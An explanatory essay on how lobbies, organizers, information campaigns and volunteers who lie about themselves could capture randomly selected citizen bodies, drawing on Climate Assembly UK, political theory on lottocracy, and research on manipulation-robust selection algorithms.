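# Can lobbying, organizers and information campaigns capture randomly selected citizen bodies?

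## Randomly selected citizen bodies and what capturing one would mean

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Ancient Athens filled many of its offices this way, and many countries still pick trial jurors by lot. Since the 1970s, organizers have also used it to convene citizen bodies, groups of ordinary people chosen wholly or partly by lot who study and discuss a public policy question, then advise on it or, in a few places, decide it. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by the non-profit DemocracyNext, reports 733 such exercises between 1986 and October 2023, based on a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

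Advocates of sortition often claim that organized interests will find a body drawn by lot harder to capture than an elected one, because its members need no donors, don't face re-election and serve only briefly. In their 2020 OECD study of these bodies, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė claim more cautiously that random selection can insulate a process from overwhelming influence by special interests. They cite a handbook by MASS LBP, a Canadian organisation that has run more than 30 such lotteries, so their support is a practitioner's reason for the design, which needs testing.

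### Three formats

Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, in the same OECD study, sorts 289 cases into twelve models, three of which matter most here. A citizens' assembly, usually of 50 to 200 people, hears evidence over several meetings and votes on recommendations. A citizens' jury is smaller, usually 12 to 50 people, and answers a narrower question. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, researchers survey a random sample, brief its members, let them talk in moderated groups and survey them again. The result is the change in their opinions, and the group does not have to agree.

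| Format | Cases in the 2020 data | Average members | Average meeting time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 6 | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed collective recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 115 | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Collective recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 14 | 226 | 1.6 consecutive days | Opinions before and after |

The averages for assemblies rest on six cases, and the labels are looser than the table suggests. British organizers have often used "assembly" for what Česnulaitytė classes as a jury, probably because an earlier round of British juries had a poor reputation. For capture, differences in what these bodies produce matter more than differences in size. Assemblies and juries produce a text that somebody has to draft. A deliberative poll produces no text to fight over, but its design is so fixed that participants have no say in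 the process, and almost everything they read and hear comes from the organizer. The organizer is the staff or contractor who recruit members, write the program, choose experts and run the meetings.

### One assembly from start to finish

Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends between January and May 2020, and its organizers documented most of the steps in its official report, *The path to net zero*. The commissioner, the institution that orders a citizen body and receives its result, was six select committees of the House of Commons, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government. They set the question, which asked members how the country should cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Parliament had put that target into law in June 2019, and the question treated it as settled, so members were not invited to debate the target itself. Commissioners set the question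 almost everywhere, although in the German-speaking part of Belgium a standing council of citizens sets the agenda. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn against questions that lead members toward a predetermined answer, but commissioners are free to ignore this advice.

Parliament then sent out 30,000 invitations, according to Climate Assembly UK's website. It sent 80% to addresses picked at random from the Royal Mail's national file and 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Whoever chooses the address list and the weighting has discretion at this stage. After that, the people invited decide whether to volunteer. In this case 1,748 said yes, a response rate of 5.8%, which is normal for Britain. Because everyone in this volunteer pool had opted in, it was no longer a random sample of the country.

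The Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit company, then had a computer pick 110 of the volunteers to fit quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. Anyone can inspect the code that made the draw, but choosing the quotas takes judgement. The organizers used the last five seats to over-represent groups that were very small or likely to drop out. Of the 108 people who turned up, 16 (about 15%) were "not very concerned" about climate change, compared with 9% in a national poll. In *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly*, DemocracyNext gives the choice of criteria to a project team drawn from the commissioner and the contractor, with an outside oversight group to approve it.

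Members heard 47 speakers, by Carbon Brief's count (*Q&A*). Four specialists, called Expert Leads, shaped the evidence. An Advisory Panel commented on the choice of speakers, the briefings and the questions for members, and parliamentary staff signed off all the work, according to Involve, the charity that ran the weekends. The organizers and their advisers therefore had most of the discretion over what information members received, as is usual. Participants had the right to request information and invite speakers in only 35% of the 157 processes for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data. Organizers may also have to filter submissions when there are too many for members to read. The Irish assembly that considered abortion received 13,075 submissions, and its staff gave members a random sample of 300, a method that leaves little room for favouritism.

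Much of the work then happened at small tables, each with a professional moderator who kept the talk on topic and made sure everyone got to speak. Moderators constantly make small choices about whom to call on next, when to move on and how to sum up. Organizers have more discretion. Climate Assembly UK's staff rearranged the seating every day and divided the members into three topic groups, using a random draw that kept each group representative. It is hard to tell from the international record how much moderators matter in practice, because Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė collected no data on their role.

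Members hold the formal power when they vote, but others usually set the threshold and help with the drafting. In *During the Assembly*, DemocracyNext recommends that a proposal should need 75 to 80% support. In a body of 108, a faction of 22 to 28 people, depending on the threshold, could then block any proposal. DemocracyNext also suggests showing draft recommendations to the commissioner and to interested groups so that they can ask for clarification. This improves the text, but it also gives them a chance to put pressure on members shortly before the vote.

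The report went back to the six committees, which could decide what to do with it. In *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021) found that several committees opened inquiries that referred to the recommendations, but that the committees at first had no clear plan for handling them. In a wider set of 289 cases, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė could trace what happened to the recommendations in 55. Public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases and none in 11%. Because outcomes are missing for most of the 289 cases, the true rate of implementation could well be lower.

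### What counts as capture

A public body is captured when a faction intentionally steers the office holders who act in the public's name, so that the faction benefits and the general public is worse off. The idea comes from the study of regulatory agencies. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, defined it as regulation that moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." They were thinking mainly of companies but allowed that a labor union or a group of activists could do the same.

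The definition needs two adjustments for a citizen body. First, the office holders include organizers, moderators and the people who select experts as well as the members, since all of them temporarily exercise part of the body's power. Second, "consistently or repeatedly" rarely fits, because most citizen bodies sit only once and a faction could steer only one result. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between degrees of capture is easier to apply. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation, whereas under strong capture it would do better to scrap or replace the arrangement. By the same test, a slanted briefing may harm the public somewhat without making the whole assembly worthless.

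A citizen body can favour one side, or reach a bad result, without being captured. If a trade association testifies under its own name and its opponents reply in the same session, members who come to agree with it have responded to open persuasion. Honest mistakes are not capture either, because nobody makes them to benefit a side. Elstub and colleagues found that dividing Climate Assembly UK into topic groups left individual members with less information about the whole question, but no faction had arranged this. Bias can also arise unintentionally. The share of the assembly's members who said they were concerned about climate change rose between the recruitment survey and the start of the assembly. The evaluators suggest telling invitees as little as possible about the topic, partly so that they do not research it in advance. Cherry-picking happens after the body has finished, so a lobby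 that persuades a minister to adopt a subsidy the assembly recommended, but drop the tax that was to pay for it, has captured the minister rather than the assembly.

The boundary between capture and persuasion is the least clear of these. A campaign can be lawful and public and still leave members hearing one side ten times as often as the other. To judge whether such a campaign amounts to capture, it helps to ask whether members know who is speaking to them and whether they have a fair chance to hear the other side's reply.

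### Why capture is hard to prove

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest, and show that the special interest acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. A result that suits a faction is not enough, because it could also come from coincidence, error, or a policy that served the public and happened to please an industry. They caution against relying on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission in place because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it establishes only that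 one interested man expected capture.

Net Zero Watch, a campaign group critical of British climate policy, alleges that the Expert Leads of Climate Assembly UK found almost all the speakers in their own personal networks, that most speakers were activists or activist academics, and that members never learned of their backgrounds. If all of this is right, it would show that the organizers had an opportunity to tilt the evidence, and perhaps that they did, but not that they meant to or that members would have voted differently after hearing other people. Elstub and colleagues found that the moderators stayed neutral and that most members thought the information balanced. This evidence is limited too, because members could judge only the speakers they heard, and Parliament commissioned both the assembly and its evaluation.

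The customs of citizen bodies make capture even harder to prove. DemocracyNext, in *Before the Assembly*, recommends that small-group discussions stay private and that organizers publish members' names, if at all, only when the process is over, so that interest groups cannot bribe or lobby them. The same privacy would hide any bribery or lobbying that still took place. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases because they think false diagnoses are more common. Experiments avoid part of the difficulty because the researcher plays the faction, so nobody has to infer intent, and a comparison group shows what would have happened without interference. Only the record of real bodies can show whether a real faction would try to capture one.

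### Where a faction could push

The steps of running an assembly suggest five ways a faction could try to capture it. It could influence the lottery through the invitation list, the make-up of the volunteer pool or the quotas. It could influence the moderators, or slant the information through the briefing papers and the list of speakers. It could target the organizers, which would achieve the most for a single effort because they control much of the lottery, the moderation and the evidence. Or it could approach members directly, with a bribe, a private conversation or a public campaign. DemocracyNext advises organizers to tell members what to do if a lobbyist contacts them and which contacts to report.

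Group polarization might strengthen a faction's influence through any of the five routes, though it is not a route itself. In group polarization, discussion moves a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned. This can happen without any faction's involvement. But if a few extra like-minded volunteers or a one-sided briefing gave the tables a slight lean at the start, an hour of discussion could move them further than the faction had on its own.

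The record of attempts to capture citizen bodies may mislead, because the body only advised in the vast majority of the cases that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė gathered. A lobby that dislikes the advice can wait and lobby the ministers who decide, which it already knows how to do. Few reported attempts on advisory bodies may therefore mean only that lobbies had little to gain. The pressure could be very different on a body with real power, such as some people now propose for decisions about AI.

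## The theoretical case for and against resistance to capture

Theorists who write about capture mostly have in mind a body that makes law or can veto it. The best-known proposal comes from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and at length in his 2024 book, *Lottocracy*. He would replace the elected legislature with 20 bodies drawn by lot, each covering a single field such as health care or trade. Each would have 450 members, according to Greene's (2026) review of the book. Members would serve three years, with a third leaving every year, and would hear experts and interested groups before voting on laws.

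### Why a lottery should make capture harder

In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), Guerrero begins with elections, arguing that voters can restrain a politician only if they know what the politician did, understand the issue and can judge whether the decision was good. Few voters know this much, and they have little reason to learn, since a single vote almost never decides an election. Politicians can therefore serve whoever can keep them in office, usually the rich and well organized. Some come to believe sincerely in the policies their backers want, and Guerrero counts them as captured too.

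Choosing members by lottery removes several ways of buying influence that depend on elections. Members need no campaign money, so no donor can decide who becomes a serious candidate or threaten to withhold funds next time. Guerrero thinks this also makes policing easier. Members drawn by lot, unlike politicians, have no lawful reason to take money from interested parties, so a payment should stand out.

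A lobby also cannot groom members in advance, because it does not know who they will be. It can spend years supporting a promising candidate for parliament, but it cannot do that for every citizen who might be drawn. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, rejects most of Guerrero's conclusions but accepts this one. He borrows an argument from Peter Stone, another theorist of lotteries, that a random draw ignores both good and bad reasons for picking somebody, so it is worth using wherever keeping out the bad reasons matters more than losing the good ones. This protects only the draw itself, and a faction could still try to influence the volunteer pool or the quotas.

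Members also serve briefly. A company that wins over an influential committee member in an elected legislature may have an ally for decades, and that ally's power grows with seniority. If members rotated, the company would have to start again with strangers every few years.

Lastly, if members hold equal shares of power, a lobby must win many of them. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh also defends random selection on grounds of political equality. He would keep an elected chamber and add one drawn by lot, which Bagg describes as mainly a check on the elected one. But a lottery alone does not make members equally powerful, because that depends on the body's internal rules. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith 2018) shows how much care the Athenians took over these rules. Fifty of the 500 members of the Athenian Council handled its main business for a tenth of the year, and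 a new chairman was drawn by lot every day. The paper contrasts this with a modern proposal by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright for a chamber whose members could serve for up to five years and keep their preferred committee seats. Owen and Smith expect the holders of important posts in such a chamber to become power-brokers and obvious targets for lobbies.

If all four claims hold, influence costs more and some of the usual channels are unavailable. But a lobby can still try to influence public opinion before the draw and the members after it, and Guerrero's critics focus on these two possibilities.

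### What a lobby could still do

A lobby that cannot groom future members individually can still try to influence the public they are drawn from. Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, expect energy companies, for instance, to keep trying to influence what people think about climate change, since any of those people might end up making the law. In his 2014 article, Guerrero had played down this risk because advertising can make a candidate likeable but gives an ordinary person little guidance on how to write a particular law. Landa and Pevnick reply that a lobby need not teach anyone the details, because it can promote a broad ideology that favours its interests and then remind those selected which side they are on. This is a fair point, although briefing and discussion might undo some of that influence, and experiments are needed to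 show how much.

Guerrero counts the lack of re-election as a protection, but Landa and Pevnick see it as the main weakness. Politicians who want to keep their jobs can sell favours only up to the point where voters would notice and punish them, whereas members drawn by lot will leave office whatever happens. A trade association could regularly find well-paid jobs for former members of the citizen body who had been helpful, and current members would expect the same reward without anyone proposing a deal.

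Landa and Pevnick consider three defences and find each inadequate. Civic duty would restrain some members, but relying on it means asking people to turn down large sums even though one person's honesty would not sustain the norm. Athens punished officials who abused their positions, but harsh penalties would deter cautious people, and the remaining members would no longer resemble the public. Compulsory service would fix that, but they think it would restrict freedom too much. The third defence, members' resemblance to the public, helps a little because a law that suits most members probably suits most citizens. It does not help when members vote on their own pensions or expect a private reward, because other citizens don't share those interests.

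Guerrero proposes rules to protect members from capture. In his 2021 version, members would earn perhaps $500,000 a year, on condition that they had no prohibited contact with interested parties, took no benefits from them before or after service, and agreed to monitoring. He points out that courts already shield jurors in high-profile trials. A critic in Boston Review objects that a country could impose similar rules on politicians, in which case the rules would give selection by lottery no advantage over elections.

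Rules against rewarding members after they leave office might still work better on people drawn by lot than on elected politicians. A company can easily give an innocent reason for hiring a former senator as an adviser, but it would find it harder to explain hiring a former bus driver who voted on its industry. However, Guerrero's 20 legislatures would take in 3,000 new members a year, so monitors could end up watching about 90,000 people if they had to follow each member for thirty years after service. Nobody has data that would settle the matter because, as Landa and Pevnick acknowledge, no country has ever been governed this way.

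The dispute also concerns how much elections restrain officials. Landa and Pevnick say voters do not need to follow policy closely, because judging results is much easier than judging laws. Guerrero doubts that voters judge results sensibly either, relying on the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that voters reward and punish incumbents for events outside their control. Landa and Pevnick answer that later studies cast serious doubt on an important part of that evidence, on natural disasters and shark attacks. In his book, Guerrero also distinguishes political accountability, which he thinks has little value by itself, from moral accountability, which he thinks members drawn by lot could have as fully as elected officials. Greene objects that the prospect of losing office is often what makes officials take their moral responsibilities seriously.

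### Who would be watching

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving these bodies binding power because everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. She also compares the idea that members are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea of representation as embodiment. Her objection is about legitimacy and would hold even without lobbying, but it also bears on capture, because people who can neither remove members nor overrule them have less reason to monitor them. Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, expects citizens to take even less interest in politics than they do now, and to find it nearly impossible to tell which members were to blame for a bad decision.

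Guerrero expects nearly the opposite. In a general legislature, he says, one or two heated topics absorb the public's attention while lobbies get their way on everything else. Standing legislatures for water, energy or farming would keep all of these topics in public view, which would make attempts at capture easier to see even where it did not make them harder. The Boston Review critic objects that few people outside the industry would know that a legislature for water quality existed, let alone have the time and money to prepare proposals for its agenda. The critic has the stronger argument, because publicity protects a body only if somebody with opposing interests is paying attention.

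In elected legislatures, rival parties provide some oversight because they have a motive to expose each other. Party discipline also largely determines how legislators vote, which limits what any one of them can sell. Owen and Smith point out that members drawn by lot would face the same lobbyists without these defences. Gastil and Wright recommend secret ballots to guard against corruption, since a briber could not check how a member voted. Owen and Smith note the drawback that colleagues and the public could not check either.

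### Short service and dependence on staff

Under rotation, members who arrive knowing little about a subject and leave soon afterwards must rely on civil servants or lobbying firms to explain the law and its effects. Permanent staff can also delay a measure they dislike until the members who passed it have gone. Landa and Pevnick call this bureaucratic capture. Longer terms would reduce it, but they would also give members more time to build relationships with lobbyists and more influence to sell.

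In *Against Lottocracy* (2018), the philosopher Lachlan Umbers also doubts that lotteries would bring the benefits their advocates promise. According to *Umbers* (2019), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, he thinks inexperience would make members very easy to lobby. He also denies that we can infer much about legislatures from good discussion in advisory juries, since legislatures attract more outside interference. Bagg, citing Umbers, predicts that the moderators of a legislature drawn by lot would become powerful political players and attract extraordinary efforts to capture them.

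Guerrero's reply deals mainly with experts. His 2021 article sketches a procedure for selecting them, although Lever complains that he leaves this unexplained. Experts would need qualifications such as advanced degrees or peer-reviewed publications and would have to disclose their funding. The legislature could then draw speakers at random from an accredited pool, so that a lobby would have to buy "an entire academic field". This is a good answer for experts, but it works less well for the advocates and interested groups who also address members. As the Boston Review critic describes the book, they might qualify through signatures and endorsements from organized groups, and well-funded lobbies are good at collecting both.

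Owen and Smith try to keep terms short without handing control to staff. They would summon a pool of 6,000 citizens, preferably by compulsion, as for jury service, and replace it every year or two. For each bill, a lottery would assign 150 to 300 of them to a temporary assembly, and a second lottery would choose its moderators. The assemblies would only review proposals made elsewhere, because Owen and Smith know of no body drawn by lot that has successfully set its own agenda. A lobby could not know far in advance whom to approach. But an independent agency would run the lotteries and pick the advisory board that oversees briefings and witnesses, and it would stay in place while everyone else rotated. Owen and Smith concede that the agency could be captured but say the random assignments reduce the risk. Choosing moderators by lot makes it pointless to bribe one in advance, but it does not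 protect against a corrupt agency, which would pick the board for every assembly.

Another way to reduce the risk of capture is to give the body less power, so that it is less worth capturing. Landa and Pevnick discuss a proposal by the political theorist John McCormick to let a randomly selected chamber veto one act of Congress a year. Congress could weaken this veto by splitting its programme into many small bills. Limiting a chamber's power enough to protect it from capture may therefore leave it with too little influence, so Landa and Pevnick prefer a body whose advice the public takes seriously but does not treat as final.

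### Narrow questions and citizen oversight juries

Bagg thinks a citizen body's resistance to capture depends more on the kind of task it has than on how much power it has. Legislation has no natural boundary, since whether to subsidize a crop depends on the budget, on trade and on what else the money could buy. Members would need years of training to form views of their own, and whoever supplied the training could steer them. Having them only vote a finished bill up or down does not solve this, because they must still judge how the bill fits with all other policy. Besides a narrow question, they need a standard for answering it that was set beforehand.

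He therefore proposes citizen oversight juries, which would review particular decisions by officials instead of making law. A jury would sit for a few days or weeks, and service would be compulsory. An outside group could bring a case, or a large enough decision, such as a big merger or defence contract, could trigger a review automatically. Each side would present its own evidence. In a case about a contract for military aircraft, the jurors would decide whether the challengers had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the winning company manipulated the officials who chose it, not whether the country needed the aircraft. A finding of capture could either overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

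This design largely avoids the objection about dependence on staff. The accusation sets the agenda, and jurors get their information from advocates whose loyalties they know instead of from an apparently neutral briefing. Jurors can learn what they need in days, so short service is only a small disadvantage. Compulsory service also removes most of the distortion from relying on volunteers, and jurors cannot vote themselves a pension.

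A jury that decides a single case is still open to the objection about rewards. Jurors do not face re-election either, and a company that gains billions from a merger has ample reason to reward them afterwards. Bagg replies that bribes and threats are cruder than the career incentives that sway officials, and easier to police through anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. These safeguards work against cash bribes but less well against a job offer two years later, although companies have little time to cultivate jurors who serve for only a few days. Lafont's objection also still applies in a milder form, since citizens would have to accept a verdict they could not contest, but on one decision instead of a whole field of law.

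Bagg admits that the legislature could bias the design of the juries, though he notes that this is true of any oversight body. His most serious worry is that an extra veto might obstruct progressive reforms and protect the status quo. A company could, for example, accuse a regulator of favouring its rivals and use the review to delay a rule it disliked. For mergers, Bagg would let lawmakers define harm to the public interest broadly enough to include dangerous concentrations of power. Jurors applying such a broad test would need more guidance, and whoever gave it would regain some of the influence that the narrow question was meant to remove.

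### Counting the people a lobby must win

To illustrate the claim about equal shares of power, suppose an assembly has 151 members and needs a simple majority of 76 votes to pass a measure. Sixty members already agree with a lobby, so it needs 16 more. It privately approaches 16 members, who all go along with it, but each has a 0.1 probability of reporting the approach, independently of the others. The probability that nobody reports is 0.9^16, or about 0.19. If the lobby instead approaches only the head organizer, who is just as likely to report, the probability that the approach stays secret is 0.9.

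On these assumptions, approaching members is much riskier than approaching the organizer. The organizer's probability of reporting would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.81 for the two routes to be equally risky. But this comparison overstates the advantage of approaching the organizer, because a corrupt member delivers a vote, while a corrupt organizer can only try to influence votes. Experiments on biased moderators give some idea of how well that works. The risk of approaching members also depends on how many more votes the lobby needs. With 70 members already on its side, it needs only six more and stays undetected with probability 0.53. With 75, it needs one, and approaching that member is no riskier than approaching the organizer.

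Both assumptions could fail. If half the members refuse, the lobby needs about 32 approaches on average to win its 16 votes, and the probability of secrecy drops to about 0.04. It would probably fall further, since people who refuse a bribe are more likely to report it than people who accept one. A failure of independence would help the lobby. Members who know the same go-between or fear the same employer may keep quiet together, and if either everyone reports or no one does, the probability of secrecy returns to 0.9. The calculation also leaves out methods that need no secret approach, such as an advertising campaign or a reputation for hiring former members.

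Many organizers require much more than a simple majority. Under a four-fifths rule, a measure in the same assembly needs 121 votes. The table shows how many members a lobby would have to win over to pass a measure that starts with 60 supporters, or to block one that starts with 130. It keeps both assumptions and counts the threshold against all 151 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

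| Rule | Members to win to pass (60 in favour) | Probability of secrecy | Members to turn to block (130 in favour) | Probability of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (76 votes) | 16 | 0.19 | 55 | 0.003 |
| Four-fifths (121 votes) | 61 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.35 |

The higher, four-fifths threshold makes it nearly impossible to push a measure through in secret and fairly easy to stop one. Whether this protects against capture depends on what the lobby wants. The rule would seriously hinder an industry seeking a new subsidy but help one trying to avoid regulation.

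Owen and Smith suggest rules with a middle band, such as one under which a bill passes with 60% support, fails below 40%, and otherwise goes back to the elected chamber. If a bill had 130 supporters, a lobby would have to win over 40 of them to stop it from passing, and 70 to defeat it outright. Owen and Smith also describe the students' union at Leeds University, where a proposal passes with 75% support in a citizen body, fails below 25%, and otherwise goes to a binding referendum. Under that rule, a lobby could force a referendum by winning over only 17 of the 130, and could then spend money on a campaign again.

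## How the lottery for seats can be manipulated

A lobby that fears exposure if it approaches members after the draw could instead try to fill seats with its own supporters. This could work because organizers draw from a pool of volunteers, so people choose whether to enter, and what they say about themselves affects their chance of a seat. It would be unlikely to work if organizers drew from the whole population and everyone drawn had to serve.

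### Why volunteers have unequal chances

Most people turn down the invitation, as 94% did for Climate Assembly UK. In DemocracySpot's *New publication*, Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto say that more than 20% may accept when the topic is very controversial. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted agreed to enter the pool. People who volunteer tend to have more education than those who don't, for instance, and those who volunteer for a climate assembly tend to care more about the climate.

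Organizers correct for this with quotas. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 of them, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). A selection algorithm finds sets of volunteers that meet every quota and picks one set at random. Many sets usually qualify, and the algorithm's rule for weighting them determines each volunteer's chance of being picked. Those chances cannot all be equal, because people from groups that rarely volunteer need better odds than everyone else to fill their group's share of the seats.

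### Why lying can pay

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and the quotas reserve exactly ten seats for a group with only 20 members in the pool. Each of the 20 has a 50% chance of a seat. The other 980 compete for 90 seats, so each has a chance of about 9.2%.

Now five of the 980 falsely claim to belong to the small group. The group appears to have 25 members, each with a 40% chance of a seat. Together the five liars win 2 seats on average, compared with about 0.46 if they had answered honestly. The 20 genuine members, whom the quota is meant to protect, win 8 seats on average instead of 10, although the assembly still meets its quotas on paper.

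Two seats in 100 will rarely decide a vote, and each additional liar gains less than the one before. Twenty liars would expect to win 5 seats between them, and however many lied, they could not win more than the 10 reserved seats. A faction would need 21 seats to block proposals under a four-fifths rule, so it would have to lie about several characteristics at once.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give a similar example with numbers based on a real pool. Only 4 of 100 volunteers for a climate panel are less concerned about climate change, and they are allotted 2 of the 10 seats. A concerned volunteer who pretends to be less concerned raises their chance of selection from about 8% to 40%. No selection rule can remove this incentive while also correcting for unequal volunteering, so the researchers study how far a rule can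 limit it.

### What selection rules can guarantee

Flanigan and colleagues measure manipulability in three ways. Internal manipulability is the most a coalition of liars can raise one of its own members' chance of selection. External manipulability is the most it can lower an outsider's chance. Composition manipulability is the number of seats it can expect to take from another group. In the example with 1,000 volunteers, each of the five liars gains about 31 percentage points, each genuine member of the small group loses 10, and two seats move from one group to another.

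The analysis assumes that liars can freely claim any characteristics and that they know the algorithm and everyone else's answers. Real liars would know less, but they could use public census figures, any code the organizers publish, and past pools, which show who tends to volunteer.

When quotas cover a single characteristic and fix the exact number of seats, a volunteer's chance of selection is the same under every rule that treats similar volunteers alike. The choice of rule matters when quotas cover several characteristics. Many organizers use a rule called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This protects volunteers in overcrowded groups, but it doesn't limit the highest chance.

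Under leximin, a volunteer can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat by lying. Suppose half the seats must go to graduates and half to people worried about climate change. The pool consists mostly of worried graduates, plus some unworried graduates and some worried non-graduates, but it has no unworried non-graduates. To meet both quotas, each worried graduate on the panel must be matched by an unworried non-graduate. There are none, so no worried graduate can get a seat. One of them then claims to be an unworried non-graduate. The hundreds of other worried graduates can now each get a small chance, but only on panels that include the liar, so leximin puts the liar on every panel. The liar's chance stays at 100% even in a larger pool of the same make-up. A coalition using the same lie can take almost half the seats. Nash welfare, a rule that maximizes the product of all the volunteers' chances,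 fails in the same way.

Gaps like this occur in real pools. Flanigan and colleagues examined eight, and none of them included anyone with the combination of the most under-represented characteristics.

The obvious remedy is a rule called Minimax, which keeps the highest chance of selection for any volunteer as low as possible. Flanigan and colleagues proved that, under a near-equivalent of this rule, the most a volunteer can gain by lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, and that no rule can improve on that rate. The proof requires the pool to contain plenty of volunteers of each type needed to fill a valid panel. Minimax is less fair, though, because in all eight real pools it left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

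Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, therefore designed a rule called Goldilocks that penalizes both very high and very low chances of selection. It minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. If *c* people in a pool of *n* lie, none of them can raise their chance of selection by more than an amount proportional to √*c*/*n*, as long as every type of volunteer in the pool is numerous. Under Leximin the gain can be proportional to *c*/*n*. The difference matters most when liars make up a constant share of the pool, such as 1%, because √*c*/*n* then falls as the pool grows while *c*/*n* stays the same.

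De Azevedo and Gölz propose MaxEntropy, a rule that makes every valid panel equally likely, as if volunteers were drawn at random repeatedly until a draw met the quotas. They proved that the most a liar can gain falls at the best possible rate as the pool grows, on much the same assumption about plentiful types. But their upper limit on any volunteer's chance of selection is *k*/(κ^*k* × *n*), where *k* is the number of seats, *n* is the size of the pool and κ is roughly the smallest share of the pool that any of the needed types makes up. For 30 seats, even if κ were as high as 0.4, the pool would need about 26 trillion people before this limit fell below 100%. The rule may work far better than this in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee any protection in a real pool.

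| Rule | Objective | Most a liar can gain as the pool grows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Raise the lowest chance | Can stay near 100 percentage points | No limit on high chances |
| Nash welfare | Maximize the product of all chances | Can stay near 100 percentage points | No limit on high chances |
| Minimax | Lower the highest chance | Shrinks in proportion to pool size | Some volunteers have no chance |
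| Goldilocks | Keep both extremes near the average | Shrinks if every type is numerous | Weaker guarantee when a type is rare |
| MaxEntropy | Make all valid panels equally likely | Shrinks in theory | Proven limit is useless at real pool sizes |

### Tests on real pools

Flanigan and colleagues also simulated liars in their eight pools and enlarged each pool by copying it. In one strategy, the liar claimed the most under-represented value of every characteristic, which requires only a rough idea of who tends not to volunteer. This strategy and the best possible lie about a single characteristic both still worked in the enlarged pools under Leximin and Nash welfare. Under the rules that hold down high chances of selection, the gains from lying fell quickly as the pools grew. The researchers conclude that organizers could substantially reduce manipulability just by doubling their pools, but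 their results suggest that this would do little for organizers who keep using Leximin.

Baharav and Flanigan tested Goldilocks on nine real pools. In seven of them, its highest and lowest chances were both within 10% of the best that any rule could achieve. Leximin's highest chance was 3.5 times the achievable minimum in the worst pool. But in four of the nine, the quotas forced every rule to give at least one volunteer a guaranteed seat. De Azevedo and Gölz found the same problem in a larger collection. They compared the highest chances under MaxEntropy, Leximin, Goldilocks and an older rule in 47 pools, and under each of the four the median was 100%. (They ran no simulated liars, so there is no test of how MaxEntropy resists them.)

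These guaranteed seats weaken the claim that a lobby cannot know in advance who will serve. Anyone who obtained the pool data and the quotas could identify the volunteers sure to be picked and approach them before the draw. De Azevedo and Gölz argue that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder. Their rule makes the draw as unpredictable as the quotas allow, but any volunteer the quotas require is still certain to be picked.

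Organizers can show that they did not rig the draw itself by publishing an anonymized list of valid panels, usually 1,000, and picking one in public with a lottery machine. Volunteers can check their own chances by counting how many panels they appear on. Baharav and Flanigan found that converting Goldilocks into such a list barely changed anybody's chance. The public draw does not protect against volunteers who lie about themselves, because the list is built from what they reported.

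### Do volunteers actually lie?

The evidence of manipulation is mainly anecdotal. Baharav and Flanigan report practitioners' impressions that people who misreport their characteristics usually want to raise their own chance of selection or take seats from another group. These people tend to claim marginalized identities, often those of groups under-represented in the pool, and prefer claims that organizers can't easily check or challenge. They seem to act alone, although Baharav and Flanigan think this could change if sortition became more politically mainstream.

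This is weak evidence, because the paper gives no counts and names no cases, and the practitioners can only have noticed the liars they caught or suspected. It does suggest that some people lie, and that they have worked out the simulated strategy without any mathematics, by claiming under-represented characteristics. It can't show how common lying is, or whether any faction has organized it. Even a reliable count from today's advisory bodies might understate how many people would lie to join a body with real power.

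### Urging supporters to volunteer

An interest group can also pursue seats without anyone lying, by encouraging its supporters to accept if they are invited. Random invitations limit the effect, because the group does not know whom the organizers will invite and most of its supporters will not be invited. Suppose organizers invite one household in 1,000, and 6% of those invited normally volunteer. A group with 100,000 supporters in separate households would receive about 100 invitations, which would normally produce six volunteers. If a campaign persuaded half of those invited to volunteer, the group would have 50. If 110 seats were filled from a pool of about 1,700 volunteers, leaving quotas aside, the group's expected seats would rise from about 0.4 to about 3.

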